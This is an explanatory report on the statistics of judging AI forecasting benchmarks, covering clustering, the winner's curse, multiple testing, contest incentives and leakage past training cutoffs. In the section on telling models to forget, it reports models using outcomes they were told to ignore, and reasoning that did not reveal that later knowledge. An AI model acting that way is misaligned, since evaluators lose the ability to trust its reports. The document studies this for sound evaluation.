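*Clustered standard errors* don't require anyone to guess ρ. The evaluator only decides which questions belong together in a *cluster*, and the observed paired differences determine how much the clustering matters. In the version that Miller gives for comparing two models, the calculation has three steps:

1. Subtract the overall average from each paired difference.
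2. Add up the results within each cluster and square each cluster's sum.
3. Add the squares, take the square root and divide by the number of questions.

Suppose six questions form two clusters of three, and one forecaster does better than average by 0.1 on every question in the first cluster and worse by 0.1 on every question in the second. The cluster sums are 0.3 and −0.3, so the clustered standard error is √0.18/6, or 0.071. Treating each question as its own cluster gives the ordinary standard error, 0.041. If good and bad results were mixed within each cluster, the sums would be closer to zero, and the clustered standard error could be lower than the ordinary one.

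Miller calculated standard errors with and without clustering for the scores of Anthropic's models on existing benchmarks. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, the clustered error was three times as large, so the questions provided only as much information as about a ninth as many independent questions. On RACE-H, another reading test, the clustered error was only 10% larger.

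*Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) connects this method to the formula for effective sample size. Suppose each cluster shifts all its scores by a random amount with variance τ², and the remaining noise has variance σ². The scores on any two questions in a cluster then have correlation ρ = τ²/(τ² + σ²). This setup assumes the same τ² in every cluster, while Miller's formula also works if scores are more correlated in some clusters than in others.

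A *cluster bootstrap* follows the same logic. The software library *evalci* (2026), for example, redraws whole clusters instead of single observations. In the mpox case, each simulated test would include all 15 countries, possibly more than once, or none.

Both methods estimate the role of chance from the differences between clusters, so they need many clusters. *GYROval* cites a usual minimum of about 50. With 11 to 20 clusters, significance tests that should give a false positive 5% of the time give one 8% to 12% of the time. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) simulated small evaluations with up to 100 clustered questions. Neither ordinary nor clustered confidence intervals contained the true value as often as they should have. For such cases, the paper recommends Bayesian models, which add an assumption about how much clusters typically differ.

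Another approach is to flip the sign of each cluster's total at random and count how often the difference is at least as large as the real one. With five clusters there are 32 combinations of signs. Even if all five clusters favour the same forecaster, two of those combinations (the real data and their mirror image) give a difference that large, so the p-value cannot be lower than 2/32, or about 0.06. With six clusters, the minimum is about 0.03. *Wild Bootstrap for Instrumental Variables Regressions with Weak and Few Clusters* (2021) also gives a minimum of five clusters for a test at the 10% level and six at the 5% level, for a related method in economics.

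### Templates and repeated horizons in ForecastBench

Automatically generated questions are easy to produce, but they often share a cause. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a bank of questions from nine sources. Four are prediction markets and forecasting sites, and the other five are datasets that software turns into questions with fixed templates. In an early count that Paleka and colleagues reproduce, 3,220 of 6,402 questions came from one database of armed conflicts, ACLED. All of these follow one of two templates, which ask whether a country will have more events of some type, such as protests, than its recent average, or more than ten times as many.

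ForecastBench samples evenly across its sources, so conflict questions don't make up half of each test. But the other datasets also use templates. Every Yahoo Finance question asks whether a share price will be higher on a later date, and every question from the database DBnomics asks the same about the temperature at a French weather station.

*Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026) backtested a forecasting system on ForecastBench questions from two dates in autumn 2025. The weather questions included temperatures at French stations, which had an average correlation of 0.93. Much of this correlation is seasonal and forecasters can anticipate it, so surprises are probably less correlated. Still, one cold day in France can determine the answers to most of the weather questions for that date.

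The forecasters' methods also create correlation between scores here. For the weather questions, Murphy's system skipped the language model and counted how often past temperatures at that time of year had exceeded the threshold. This method scored 59 on the Brier Index (higher is better), compared with 51 for Cassi, an AI system near the top of the ForecastBench leaderboard. The comparison covers 119 outcomes, but a single design decision probably explains most of the lead.

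Each dataset question in ForecastBench also has up to eight horizons, from a week to ten years. One of Murphy's examples is a question about whether the share price of Campbell's, the soup company, would be higher than in late October 2025. The price fell from about $30 to about $20. The question resolved No after one week, one month and three months, so a forecaster who expected a rise was wrong three times because of the same decline.

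These repetitions can make a test look much larger than it is. Karger and colleagues compared humans and models on 200 questions, which produced 498 scored forecasts. The full set for language models also included combinations of two questions, such as the probability that both events would happen. A conference presentation by ForecastBench (2025) put the total at about 11,250 forecasts per set, about 9,000 of them on combinations. The outcome of a combination is fully determined by the outcomes of its two questions.

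Murphy's test had 791 outcomes from 400 questions. Some questions appeared on both dates, so only 355 were distinct. Murphy compared the system with Cassi and other outside systems using a bootstrap that redraws single outcomes, and notes that this ignores the dependence between horizons. The system led Cassi on dataset questions by 3.1 index points, with p < 0.001, or at least 3.3 standard errors. With about three horizons per question and a correlation of 0.5 between them, the lead would be about 2.3 standard errors, which is still significant. Shared templates and dates could reduce that number further, but the published figures don't show by how much.

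### One period is one cluster

Even questions about unrelated subjects usually come from the same few months. Paleka and colleagues use a simple model to show what can go wrong. In the model, a hidden coin flip sets the chance of every event in a test to either 2/3 or 1/3. Someone who doesn't know the result of the flip should forecast 1/2 for each event. Another forecaster always says 2/3.

The outcomes in this model have a correlation of 1/9, so no number of questions can be worth more than nine independent ones for comparing these two forecasters. Half the time, the hidden coin favours the forecaster who says 2/3, who then has a Brier score about 0.028 better. With 1,000 questions, the usual calculation would put this lead at more than five standard errors. Yet averaged over both results of the hidden flip, this forecaster is worse by 0.028. (The same effect lets contestants gamble on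 a hidden event to win a ranking.)

For someone forecasting 2025 from September 2024, the US presidential election was a shared cause with an unknown outcome. It affected questions on student loans, trade and many other subjects that an evaluator would probably have put in separate clusters.

Clustering standard errors by period cannot solve this problem when a test covers only one period, because there is only one cluster. Deviations from the average add up to zero over the whole test, so the formula gives a standard error of exactly zero. A cluster bootstrap also gives zero, because it redraws the same period every time.

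Making the questions more varied only partly helps. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) criticise benchmarks built on recurring data sources because their questions are highly correlated. They instead had AI agents write 1,499 questions from news articles and from explanations of revenue forecasts for large US companies. To check for variety, they had a language model compare random pairs of questions on the same topic, and it rated 70% of them as completely different.

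Questions about different events can share a cause. All 1,499 of the paper's questions were meant to resolve between 15 October and 31 December 2025, and 121 concerned diplomacy over the war in Gaza. The release of hostages and the number of aid trucks entering Gaza both depended on the course of the war. Google's Gemini 3 Pro ranked first in all 10,000 of the paper's bootstrap samples. This is good evidence that it would also have come first on other questions from that autumn, but weaker evidence that it would have done so in other periods.

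ForecastBench's human forecasts from July 2024 have the same weakness. Dominus (2026) points out in *The Copier Line* that the 39 superforecasters took part in only one round, while AI systems have entered 33. On the 57 market questions from that round that had resolved by August 2026, the superforecasters' Brier score was 0.017 better than the market's, with a 95% interval from 0.002 to 0.035. The interval comes from redrawing those questions, so it cannot show how the same people would have done on another date. ForecastBench adjusts scores for question difficulty, but this does not remove the luck of a single date.

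The remedy is to test forecasters in several separate periods. Paleka and colleagues add that in a backtest the as-of dates must differ too. If a set of questions about early 2025 and a set about late 2025 both have an as-of date of September 2024, both depend on guessing who wins the election. Moving one set's as-of date to after the election leaves only the other set dependent on that guess.

Separate periods also allow a simple test that needs no assumptions about correlations within each period. *AI Forecasting in 2026* lists the head-to-head scores of the best bots' team against the professionals in four consecutive quarterly tournaments, from the third quarter of 2024 to the second quarter of 2025. The scores were −11.3, −8.9, −17.7 and −20.0, and negative scores mean the professionals did better. Treating each quarter as one observation gives an average of −14.5 with a standard error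 of 2.6, which is statistically significant even with only four observations (p ≈ 0.01).

The spread of the scores also roughly indicates how much the period mattered. Their standard deviation is about 5 points, roughly what the choice of questions alone would produce, judging by the confidence intervals within each quarter. Large shocks specific to each quarter would probably have spread the scores further apart. But four quarters are too few to rule out moderate shocks, and the bots also changed between tournaments.

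## Picking the best of many forecasters

The tests described so far compare two forecasters that the evaluator chose before seeing any scores. A leaderboard compares many forecasters, and the resulting claim is usually about the one that came first. The winner has usually been lucky as well as skilled, so its score tends to overstate its skill, an effect called the *winner's curse*.

### The best of 100 equal bots

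Suppose 100 bots are equally skilled and their luck is independent. Their average scores then differ only by chance, and the best of them will on average lie about 2.5 standard errors above the true mean they all share. For n entries, *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* gives this formula for the expected lead in standard errors:

(0.2069 × ln(ln n) + 0.942)⁴

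In practice the bots answer the same questions, and many use the same few language models, so their luck is correlated. Luck that all bots share raises or lowers every score without affecting who wins. If every pair of bots' scores has correlation ρ, the expected lead is multiplied by √(1 − ρ).

| Correlation between entries | 10 entries | 100 entries | 1,000 entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 3.2 |
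| 0.5 | 1.1 | 1.8 | 2.3 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.0 |

*Gaussian Extreme Values* (Nobel, 2023) shows that, for normally distributed scores with any correlation, the expected lead of the best of n entries is at most √(2 ln n) standard errors, or about 3.0 for 100 entries.

Shared luck still affects comparisons between the bots and humans. If most bots make the same mistake and the mistake happens to improve their scores, those bots will all look better than the humans.

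In Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results*, the top ten of 173 bots had average peer scores between 13.2 and 18.9, with standard errors of roughly 2.2 points. If all 173 bots were equally good, we would expect the best to score only about 6, so the winner's 18.9 must mostly reflect skill. The order within the top ten is much less informative, because first and last were 5.7 points apart, and ten equally good bots with independent luck would typically be about 7 points apart.

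### When the most accurate forecasters don't win

Aldous simulated contests with 300 forecasters and 100 questions. The forecasters' typical errors ranged evenly from 0 to 30 percentage points. The winner was most often around the 100th most accurate forecaster, and the most accurate ones never won.

The best forecasters all gave nearly the true probabilities, so they all got nearly the same score, as if they were a single contestant. The less accurate ones erred in many different directions, and a few happened to err towards the actual outcome on most questions. For example, if each of 100 events has a 50% chance, a perfect forecaster's squared errors add up to 25. Someone who randomly says 30% or 70% averages a total of 29, with a standard deviation of 1.8. With enough such contestants, one will probably finish three standard deviations below that average, at less than 24, and beat the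 perfect forecaster.

This result depends on the contest including near-perfect forecasters. When the smallest error was 15 points, the more accurate forecasters were more likely to win, though less reliably than one might expect. Aldous also assumed that contestants' errors were independent. Real forecasters read the same news and often err in the same direction, which leaves fewer chances to win by luck.

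Winning margins in real contests can be tiny. In *Who has the best probabilities?*, MacKay (2025) describes winning, by 0.002 Brier points, a university department's contest to forecast the 64 matches of the 2010 football World Cup. MacKay's rule of thumb is that a winner is almost certainly the best forecaster only if the lead is more than 0.02.

Repeated contests show how much of their lead winners lose the next time. Five of the top 15 entrants in the 2022 forecasting contest run by the blog Astral Codex Ten entered again the next year, and on average they came 395th out of about 3,300 (*Who Predicted 2023?*, 2024). That is the 88th percentile, so they were better than most entrants but had needed luck to reach the top. As a rough guide, if luck varies as much between entrants as skill does, about half of a winner's lead over the average entrant is luck.

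### Correcting for many comparisons

The same problem affects significance tests. Metaculus gives the example of flipping 100 fair coins five times each. About three of them will land heads every time, and anyone who looked only at those three would think those coins were biased. Similarly, if 100 bots are exactly as good as a human team and their luck is independent, there is a 92% chance that at least one of them will appear significantly better at the usual 5% level.

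The *Bonferroni correction* divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. With 100 bots, each needs a p-value below 0.0005 instead of 0.05, or a lead of 3.48 standard errors instead of 1.96. This keeps the chance of even one false positive at or below 5%, whatever the correlation between the bots. A test with 80% power then needs about 2.4 times as many questions. If the bots are highly correlated, the correction is stricter than necessary, because 100 near-copies of one bot don't create 100 separate chances of a false positive.

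A less strict approach is to control the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of false positives among all the results that count as significant. The standard procedure, by Benjamini and Hochberg, works as follows:

1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the smallest with 0.05/100, the second smallest with 2 × 0.05/100, and so on.
3. Find the last p-value that is below its threshold, and count it and all smaller ones as significant.

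Suppose the four smallest p-values are 0.0002, 0.0008, 0.0012 and 0.0019, and all the others are above 0.05. All four bots pass under this procedure, but only the first would pass with Bonferroni. The procedure suits a list of promising bots, where one mistake in twenty is tolerable. Bonferroni is more appropriate for the claim that some AI system has beaten the best humans, because a single false positive would make that claim wrong.

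The number of tests to correct for depends on how the evaluator chose what to test. Dominus, who compared hundreds of ForecastBench entries with market prices, treats Cassi and the superforecasters separately because other people had already singled them out. Their p-values of 0.004 and 0.017 would pass a Bonferroni correction for two tests but not for hundreds. Correcting for only two is fair only if those other people did not pick them for their scores on the same questions. Cassi may not meet that condition, since it was near the top of the leaderboard when the Forecasting Research Institute named it.

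Neither correction reduces the winner's score. Even if a lead is real, it will probably be smaller on new questions.

### Gambling on a hidden event

Some forecasts are much more likely than others to produce an extreme score. In the hidden-coin model of Paleka and colleagues, the chance of heads is either 2/3 or 1/3, and it is the same for every flip. The table shows the expected log score per flip for two forecasters who each bet on one state of the coin and for a calibrated forecaster who always says 1/2.

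| Forecast for heads | If the true chance is 2/3 | If the true chance is 1/3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 2/3 | −0.64 | −0.87 | −0.75 |
| Always 1/3 | −0.87 | −0.64 | −0.75 |
| Always 1/2 | −0.69 | −0.69 | −0.69 |

The calibrated forecaster has the best expected score averaged across the two cases, but only the second-best in each case, so one of the two gamblers nearly always wins. With 100 flips, the calibrated forecaster wins about 4% of the time, when the share of heads is close to half. With 1,000 flips, it almost never wins. Adding questions normally helps the better forecaster, but here it helps the gamblers because all the questions depend on the same hidden event.

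A forecasting system can gamble without anyone intending it. If many systems with different biases forecast events in the year after an election, the one that was overconfident that the actual winner would win will probably come first. Paleka and colleagues say it is unclear whether current language models do this, since a model would have to apply the same assumption across questions, and models are not very consistent.

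Forecasters sometimes gamble on purpose to win a contest. The 2022 Astral Codex Ten contest had 508 entrants and 71 yes-or-no questions. The winner, Ryan Kupyn, explained in Astral Codex Ten's *Who Predicted 2022?* (2023) that he chose answers to maximise the chance of winning. Kupyn thought other entrants were underestimating the chance that Russia would invade Ukraine, and that an invasion would also affect inflation and asset prices. Because "last place was no worse than second", Kupyn gave more extreme forecasts on all these questions than each one justified on its own. Kupyn expected to have done much worse than the average entrant if there had been no invasion. The eighth-place entrant admitted to a similar strategy in their pseudonym.

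### What contests reward

A proper scoring rule rewards honest forecasts only if forecasters care about their expected score. If only the top few places earn a prize, a forecaster may have a better chance of winning with forecasts that score worse on average but vary more in score.

In *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, Sempere and Lawsen (2021) measured this incentive in simulations. In one simulation, a perfect forecaster competed against 30 others on five questions with numerical answers. Reporting the true probability distributions gave a 13.5% chance of finishing in the top three. Distorting one of the five forecasts raised this to 16.2%, and distorting two raised it to 17.3%. These gains are probably slightly too high because they come from the best of many distortions Sempere and Lawsen tried (the winner's curse).

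In another simulation, 35 forecasters answered ten yes-or-no questions. Some of the skilled forecasters chose the question whose probability they considered closest to 50% and changed their answer to 0% or 100% at random. This group reached the top five more often than any other. Equally skilled forecasters who answered honestly reached it less often than even the unskilled group.

The benefit of distorting a single forecast shrinks quickly as the number of questions grows, and in the first simulation it was much smaller after about ten questions. Such distortion should therefore be a minor problem in a tournament with hundreds of questions, such as Metaculus's spring contest, which had a $50,000 prize pool. A forecaster could still benefit from betting on an event that affects many questions.

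One remedy is to award the prize by lottery, with better scores earning more tickets. Sempere and Lawsen note that the number of tickets must rise with the score steeply enough to reward effort, but not so steeply that forecasters again benefit from gambling. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and Vaughan, 2021) presents a contest in which honesty is the best strategy and the best forecaster becomes almost certain to win as the number of events grows. But honesty is guaranteed only if forecasters believe that learning about one event wouldn't help them predict the others. This condition fails when the events share a cause, such as an election.

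### Choosing a team on separate questions

Sample splitting removes most of the winner's curse. The evaluator picks the best forecasters on one set of questions and tests them on another, so luck on the first set doesn't raise their test scores.

In the spring tournament, Metaculus set aside the 100 questions that its professionals also answered and ranked the bots on the remaining 227. The top ten became the bot team. Metaculus then compared the team's combined forecast, usually the median, with the professionals' combined forecast on the shared questions, of which 99 could be scored. Because this is a single comparison, it needs no correction for the number of bots.

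Metaculus (2026) also compared teams of other sizes with the professionals, and a team of four did best. Reporting that team as the main result would have reintroduced the problem, because Metaculus would have chosen the team's size by its results on the test questions. Metaculus instead used the top ten, as it had since early 2025.

A remaining weakness is that both sets of questions covered the same months and their outcomes shared many causes, because Metaculus drew the professionals' questions at random from each week's bot questions. A bot that guessed correctly about a war or an election could have raised its score on both sets. Choosing the team by scores from an earlier tournament would avoid this, but would leave out bots that had entered or improved since.

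Metaculus ranks bots by the sum of their peer scores instead of the average. A bot that answers only a few questions can easily get a high average by luck, but not a high total. In the spring, a bot called futuresearch answered just 51 questions. Its average would have put it in the top five, but its total put it 41st.

But total scores also reward participation. Preseen-Chestnut averaged 18.3 points on 228 questions and finished behind manticAI, which averaged 16.0 on 293. This can make a bot look better against humans, many of whom answer only a few questions. *AI Forecasting in 2026* gives an example from the summer 2025 Metaculus Cup, where one of Metaculus's bots came 37th out of 551. Only 51 participants had answered more than three quarters of the questions, and the bot also ranked 37th among them.

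### Selection that nobody reports

A public leaderboard shows how many forecasters took part, but the number behind a success story is usually unknown because people whose bots lost money have little reason to talk about it. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, one founder reports beating the stock market by 25%. If returns over the period had a standard deviation of 12 percentage points (an invented figure), about one in 50 unskilled funds would do as well. The post acknowledges that this could be luck, but adds that the company had also beaten two prediction markets by similar margins.

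If the bot really turned $35 into $2 million, as reported, luck is a much less plausible explanation. Someone who makes only fair bets has at most a 1 in 57,000 chance of multiplying their money that much, so tens of thousands of unskilled bettors would have to try before one such success became likely.

Backtests make hidden selection especially easy, because a developer can try many prompts, models and ways of combining forecasts on the same questions and publish only the best result. Suppose a developer tests 20 equally good prompts on 300 independent questions, and the difference between any two prompts' Brier scores on the same question has a standard deviation of 0.10. The best prompt's overall score will, on average, look about 0.008 better than the typical prompt's by luck alone, which is about a third of the gap between superforecasters and the general public on ForecastBench. With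 1,000 prompts, which software can easily generate and test, the apparent improvement rises to about 0.013.

Metaculus published results for eleven of its spring bots that used the same model, DeepSeek-R1, with different search setups. The best one averaged 3.5 points, with a 95% interval from −2.0 to 9.0, and Metaculus concluded that the differences between the bots could be noise. If a company had run the same comparison privately and published only the best result, readers could not have known that it was one of eleven.

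Developers should report how many variants they tried, because readers need that number to apply a Bonferroni correction. They should also test the final system on questions they haven't used for tuning. If they change the system after seeing the results, those questions become part of the tuning set, and the next test needs new ones.

Tuning on a backtest can also select for leakage. If one search setup lets through more articles published after the as-of date, it will tend to score better, and a developer who keeps the best-scoring setup will keep the leak. Fresh questions from the same backtest won't reveal the problem, because the leak improves those scores too.

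## Training cutoffs and what a model may already know

Evaluators can keep a model from answering a backtest from memory by asking only about events that became known after its training cutoff. This works only if the model's knowledge ends at that date, and developers publish cutoffs for a different purpose.

### What a stated cutoff covers

Developers state a cutoff to warn users that answers about later events may be unreliable. Paleka and colleagues point out that the date may describe only *pretraining*, the first and largest stage of training, in which the model learns to predict text. Developers then tune the model, partly on people's ratings of its answers, and may collect those ratings months later. Paleka and colleagues think this leaks a small amount of newer information. In *The Memorization Problem*, Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025) see no evidence that such tuning extends a model's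 knowledge. Both could be right, since a few newer facts would be hard to notice but could still include the answer to a particular question.

Some developers, such as Mistral and DeepSeek, state no cutoff for some or all of their models. Google gives March 2026 for Gemini 3.6 Flash but notes that knowledge in some domains may end in January 2025. Researchers sometimes use different dates for the same model. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B, *OracleProto* (Ma, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) recorded 30 January 2024, while *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used June 2024. The difference did not affect either paper's tests, because their unseen questions came from much later. But if the June date is right, an evaluator who relied on the January date could wrongly treat questions from spring 2024 as unseen.

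Recent facts can also come from the *system prompt*, the hidden instructions that a company places before each conversation. The system prompt for Anthropic's Claude app reportedly mentioned Donald Trump's inauguration on 20 January 2025, although the model's cutoff was November 2024. If someone had used the app to backtest questions about the 2024 election, the prompt would have given the model the answer.

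Paleka and colleagues found a possible case of knowledge past the cutoff in the August 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, which has a stated cutoff of October 2023. When they asked when Joe Biden met Xi Jinping in 2023, the model answered that it knew of no such meeting. After they added a system prompt giving its cutoff as November 2023, it correctly answered that the two had met on 15 November in San Francisco. Officials did not announce the meeting until 8 November.

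Paleka and colleagues do not count this as confirmed leakage. A November visit by Xi was already under discussion in October, so the model could have guessed the most likely date. But the example shows that a model's denial is weak evidence of ignorance, because adding one sentence changed the answer.

Lopez-Lira and colleagues tested the same version of GPT-4o on much more data, asking it for the S&P 500's closing value on thousands of days. Its answers were off by an average of 0.6% for days before the cutoff and 17% for days after it. When shown each day's front-page headlines from the Wall Street Journal without the date, it named the right year 98% of the time before the cutoff and 29% afterwards, so the stated cutoff seems roughly right.

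The model still named the exact day for 8% of the later headline sets. The paper describes the later results as essentially random guessing, but a random guess among about 500 days would be right only 0.2% of the time. Some headlines probably give away their date, for example by mentioning an election. A little knowledge from after the cutoff would also raise accuracy.

### The shrinking window

The release date is a safer bound than the stated cutoff. A model stores what it has learned in its *weights*, the numbers that training adjusts. If these stay frozen after release, and the model has no search tool or updated system prompt, it cannot have information about later events. Evaluators can be sure that a downloadable model's weights are unchanged, but for other models they depend on the provider. *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts* (Fezzi, 2026) reports that when Fezzi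 requested Gemini 3.5 Flash in October 2026, Google's service answered with the newer 3.6 Flash.

As a compromise, Paleka and colleagues suggest leaving a buffer of a few months after the stated cutoff. This would cover the GPT-4o example and probably some of the newer tuning data. But cutoffs have moved closer to release dates, so a buffer now takes up most of the time between them.

| Model | Stated cutoff | Date of version or model card | Time between | Left after a three-month buffer |
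|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | October 2023 | August 2024 | about 9 months | about 6 months |
| GPT-5.5 | 1 December 2025 | 23 April 2026 | almost 5 months | almost 2 months |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | March 2026 | July 2026 | 3 to 4 months | less than 1 month |

The training cutoff for Claude Opus 5.5 is June 2026. Fezzi tested it in mid-October, so a three-month buffer after the cutoff would have left about two weeks of events to ask about. An evaluator who uses only events after the release date has no questions on the day a model comes out and must wait for events to happen, as in a live test.

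Comparing several models shortens the usable period further, because the questions must come after the latest of their cutoffs. Fezzi had four models forecast whether late-stage cancer trials would run to completion. The registry first listed 136 suitable trials as completed or stopped after GPT-5.5's cutoff, but only 43 after all the stated cutoffs. Only nine of those 43 had stopped early. The fourth model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, has no stated cutoff, so it may have seen some of the 43 outcomes in training.

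Evaluators also need to know when an outcome could first have been known, which can be long before a database records it. Of the 136 trials, 27 had finished collecting data on their main outcome before 2024. News about them could have been in the training data even though their official status changed only after the cutoff. Fezzi therefore also used a stricter set, which left out trials that had finished collecting those data more than six months before the cutoff.

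Some researchers report their main results on events before the training cutoff and add a small later sample as a check. If accuracy is not significantly lower in the later sample, they conclude that memory played no role. Lopez-Lira and colleagues object that a small sample can easily miss a large drop. They argue that if the later sample is big enough to be informative, its results should be the main ones.

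Researchers can get a longer window by using older models. Jajal, Mucha and colleagues (2026), in *Global Merger-Arbitrage Forecasting with Language Models*, forecast the outcomes of 404 company takeovers announced between February and December 2025, using only language models with cutoffs before 31 January 2025. They applied the same limit to the models that searched their document collection, since these also learn from text. However, the models' knowledge was more than a year old when the paper appeared.

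### Telling a model to forget

Most resolved questions concern events before current models' training cutoffs, so researchers have looked for ways to use those questions anyway. Much of the evidence comes from finance, where using later information in a backtest is called *look-ahead bias*.

One way to detect this bias is to ask for something that nobody could have predicted. Sarkar and Vafa (2024), in *Lookahead Bias in Pretrained Language Models*, gave a model transcripts of calls between companies and their investors from September to November 2019 and asked it to predict each company's risks for 2020. The term "COVID-19", which did not exist when the calls took place, appeared in 6.8% of the answers. They also had a model predict the winners of very close US House elections from the candidates' biographies, and it was right 70–80% of the time. These tests can show that a model used later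 knowledge, but they cannot rule it out, because an answer that mentions "supply chain problems" instead of COVID-19 may draw on the same memory.

The easiest remedy is to tell the model something like "use only information from before 2010". This does not change the weights, so the model retains everything it has learned. Lopez-Lira and colleagues gave GPT-4o such an instruction and asked, for each quarter, whether US economic growth would exceed 2.5%. It was right 97.6% of the time for quarters before the cutoff in the instruction and 98.0% of the time for quarters after it. For quarters after its actual training cutoff, its accuracy was 40%, though this figure is based on at most six quarters.

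Li and colleagues tested the same idea on forecasting questions, using nine models and 477 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus tournaments. About 200 of the questions had resolved before every model's training cutoff, and the rest resolved after all the cutoffs. Without any instruction, the models did far better on the earlier questions. Telling them to use only knowledge from before 1 January 2023 closed 48% of the gap. The instruction closed 91% of the gap for business questions, but only 33% for politics and geopolitics. Li and colleagues suggest that knowledge of heavily reported events is harder to suppress.

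Reading the models' reasoning did not reveal the problem. When Li and colleagues asked for step-by-step reasoning, more than 98% of the explanations did not explicitly mention later events. The three models trained specifically to reason mentioned them slightly less often than the other six, but their remaining gap was larger (0.097 Brier points compared with 0.067).

Another explanation for the gap is that the later questions were harder. To check this, Li and colleagues scored the Metaculus community's forecasts from the first two weeks of each question. The Brier scores were similar, at 0.232 for the earlier questions and 0.243 for the later ones.

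But this check does not account for how far ahead the model had to forecast. A model that followed the instruction would have been forecasting at most about 15 months ahead on the earlier questions, but more than two years ahead on the later ones. The human forecasters had up-to-date information for both. Such a model should therefore do somewhat worse on the later questions, so the 52% may overstate how badly the instruction failed.

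Some answers clearly broke the rule. When asked whether a new country would join NATO in 2023, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a probability of 100% and explained that the Turkish and Hungarian parliaments had ratified the accession, which they had not done by 1 January. Other answers are impossible to judge. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a 4% chance of a lasting ceasefire between Russia and Ukraine by the end of 2023, explaining that such ceasefires are rare. It may have used training data showing that there was none, but a careful forecaster without that information could have given the same answer for the same reason.

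Lopez-Lira and colleagues argue that this ambiguity is general. A correct forecast may come from skill or memory, and a wrong one may come from ignorance or from a model that has memorized the outcome but answers as if it had not. So even if an instruction to ignore memorized outcomes lowered accuracy to a believable level, that would not prove the model had stopped using them. The same applies to extra training meant to make a model forget, unless researchers can inspect the model's internals and confirm that the knowledge is gone.

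The argument is correct for forecasts considered on their own. But researchers can still learn whether an instruction works on average if they also assume, for example, that two sets of questions are equally hard. Results so far suggest that the instruction does not work on average.

### Removing names and dates

Another approach is to hide what a question is about, so the model cannot connect it to an outcome it remembers. Glasserman and Lin (2023), in *Assessing Look-Ahead Bias in Stock Return Predictions Generated By GPT Sentiment Analysis*, tried this with news headlines about companies. Their software replaced the company's name, its abbreviation and the names of up to 20 of its products with "Blahblahblah". GPT-3.5 then judged whether each headline was good or bad news, and a simulated portfolio bought or bet against the company's shares for a day.

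Hiding company names raised profits during the training period, but it should have reduced them if the model remembered share prices. With one collection of headlines, the average daily return was 0.31% without names and 0.25% with them (p = 0.066). With another, it was 0.14% without names and 0.11% with them (p = 0.017).

Glasserman and Lin attribute this to a *distraction effect*, in which general knowledge about a company interferes with reading the headline. For example, GPT-3.5 rated Pfizer's $160 billion offer for the drug company Allergan as bad news for Allergan's shares when the headline included the name, and as good news when the name was removed. The shares rose 6% at first, but fell 15% when the deal collapsed six months later. If the model had memorized the collapse, this made its one-day forecast worse.

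Comparing scores with and without names measures two effects at once, and they can cancel out. Finding no difference therefore does not rule out leakage.

Hiding names also often fails to hide the company. In one of Glasserman and Lin's own examples, the software removed the name of the chipmaker AMD from a headline about merger talks but left in Xilinx, the company it was talking to. Longer texts contain more clues:

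- Sarkar and Vafa found that a model could name the company in 70% of excerpts from investor calls after they had removed its name.
- Lopez-Lira and colleagues also removed numbers, places and dates. GPT-4o still identified every call by Apple, Meta and Microsoft, and gave the correct quarter and year for 93% of Apple's.
- Fezzi described 675 cancer trials to four models without their titles or registry numbers. The models returned the exact eight-digit number for 43% to 69% of the trials.

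These figures are minimums, because a model may have memorised an outcome without being able to name the company or trial. Asking a model whether it recognises the company or trial is not a useful check either, since Fezzi's models answered yes for between 89% and 99% of the trials.

For most forecasting questions, hiding the subject would also remove the information a forecaster needs. Without the name, the question about OpenAI's share listing becomes whether some company will file a form by some date, and nobody could do much better than the base rate. Lopez-Lira and colleagues therefore add a second condition for this method, that the model must still show skill on the masked version. Otherwise, a poor score could mean that the model is a bad forecaster or that the masking removed too much.

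### Models trained only on old text

The most thorough solution is to train a new model only on text written up to the as-of date, so that it has no later knowledge to suppress.

In *Mind the Gap*, Lazaridou, Kuncoro and colleagues (2021) measured how much a training cutoff changes what a model can predict. They trained identical models on equal amounts of text. One group saw nothing from after 2017, while the other also saw text from 2018 and 2019. They then tested both groups on other articles from those two years. The models with the earlier cutoff had 6% to 16% higher *perplexity* (a measure of how badly a model predicts text), and the difference grew for later months. This disadvantage is desirable in a backtest, because a forecaster at the end of 2017 would not have read anything from 2018 or 2019 either.

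The main problem is the computing needed to train a separate model for each as-of date. *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* reduces this by training on text in chronological order and saving a copy of the model for every month from 2013 to 2024. The largest models have 4 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) and were trained on a trillion *tokens* (words or parts of words). Earlier date-limited models performed much worse than ordinary ones, and the paper finds that this gap narrows as models get larger.

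A backtest of a small, date-limited model can show whether a forecasting method works with that model, but not whether a company's bot built on a much more capable model, such as the latest version of Claude or GPT, is as good as the company claims.

Even these models can leak later information if their training texts are misdated, for example because someone edited a web page after its stated publication date. The choice of texts can also cause leakage. Sarkar and Vafa give the example of a collection of old financial news that covers only companies that still exist. Every article may predate the as-of date, but the model would be trained only on news about companies that survived.

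## Measuring how much leakage inflates a score

An evaluator who cannot keep later knowledge out of a model can instead estimate the *inflation*, the amount by which leakage improves the model's score, and subtract it. Most attempts start by comparing the model's scores on questions that resolved before and after its training cutoff. If the model did better on the earlier questions, the evaluator suspects that it remembered some of the answers.

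### The before-and-after check

Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, made this kind of comparison on questions whose answers no model could have remembered. For each of five leading models, they kept only ForecastBench questions that had resolved at least 30 days after the model's stated cutoff, then split them at the median resolution date. The score was the crowd's Brier score minus the model's, so higher was better. Four of the five models did significantly better on the older half, by 0.044 to 0.061. An auditor who saw the same gap between questions resolved before and after a cutoff would have attributed it to leakage in all four models.

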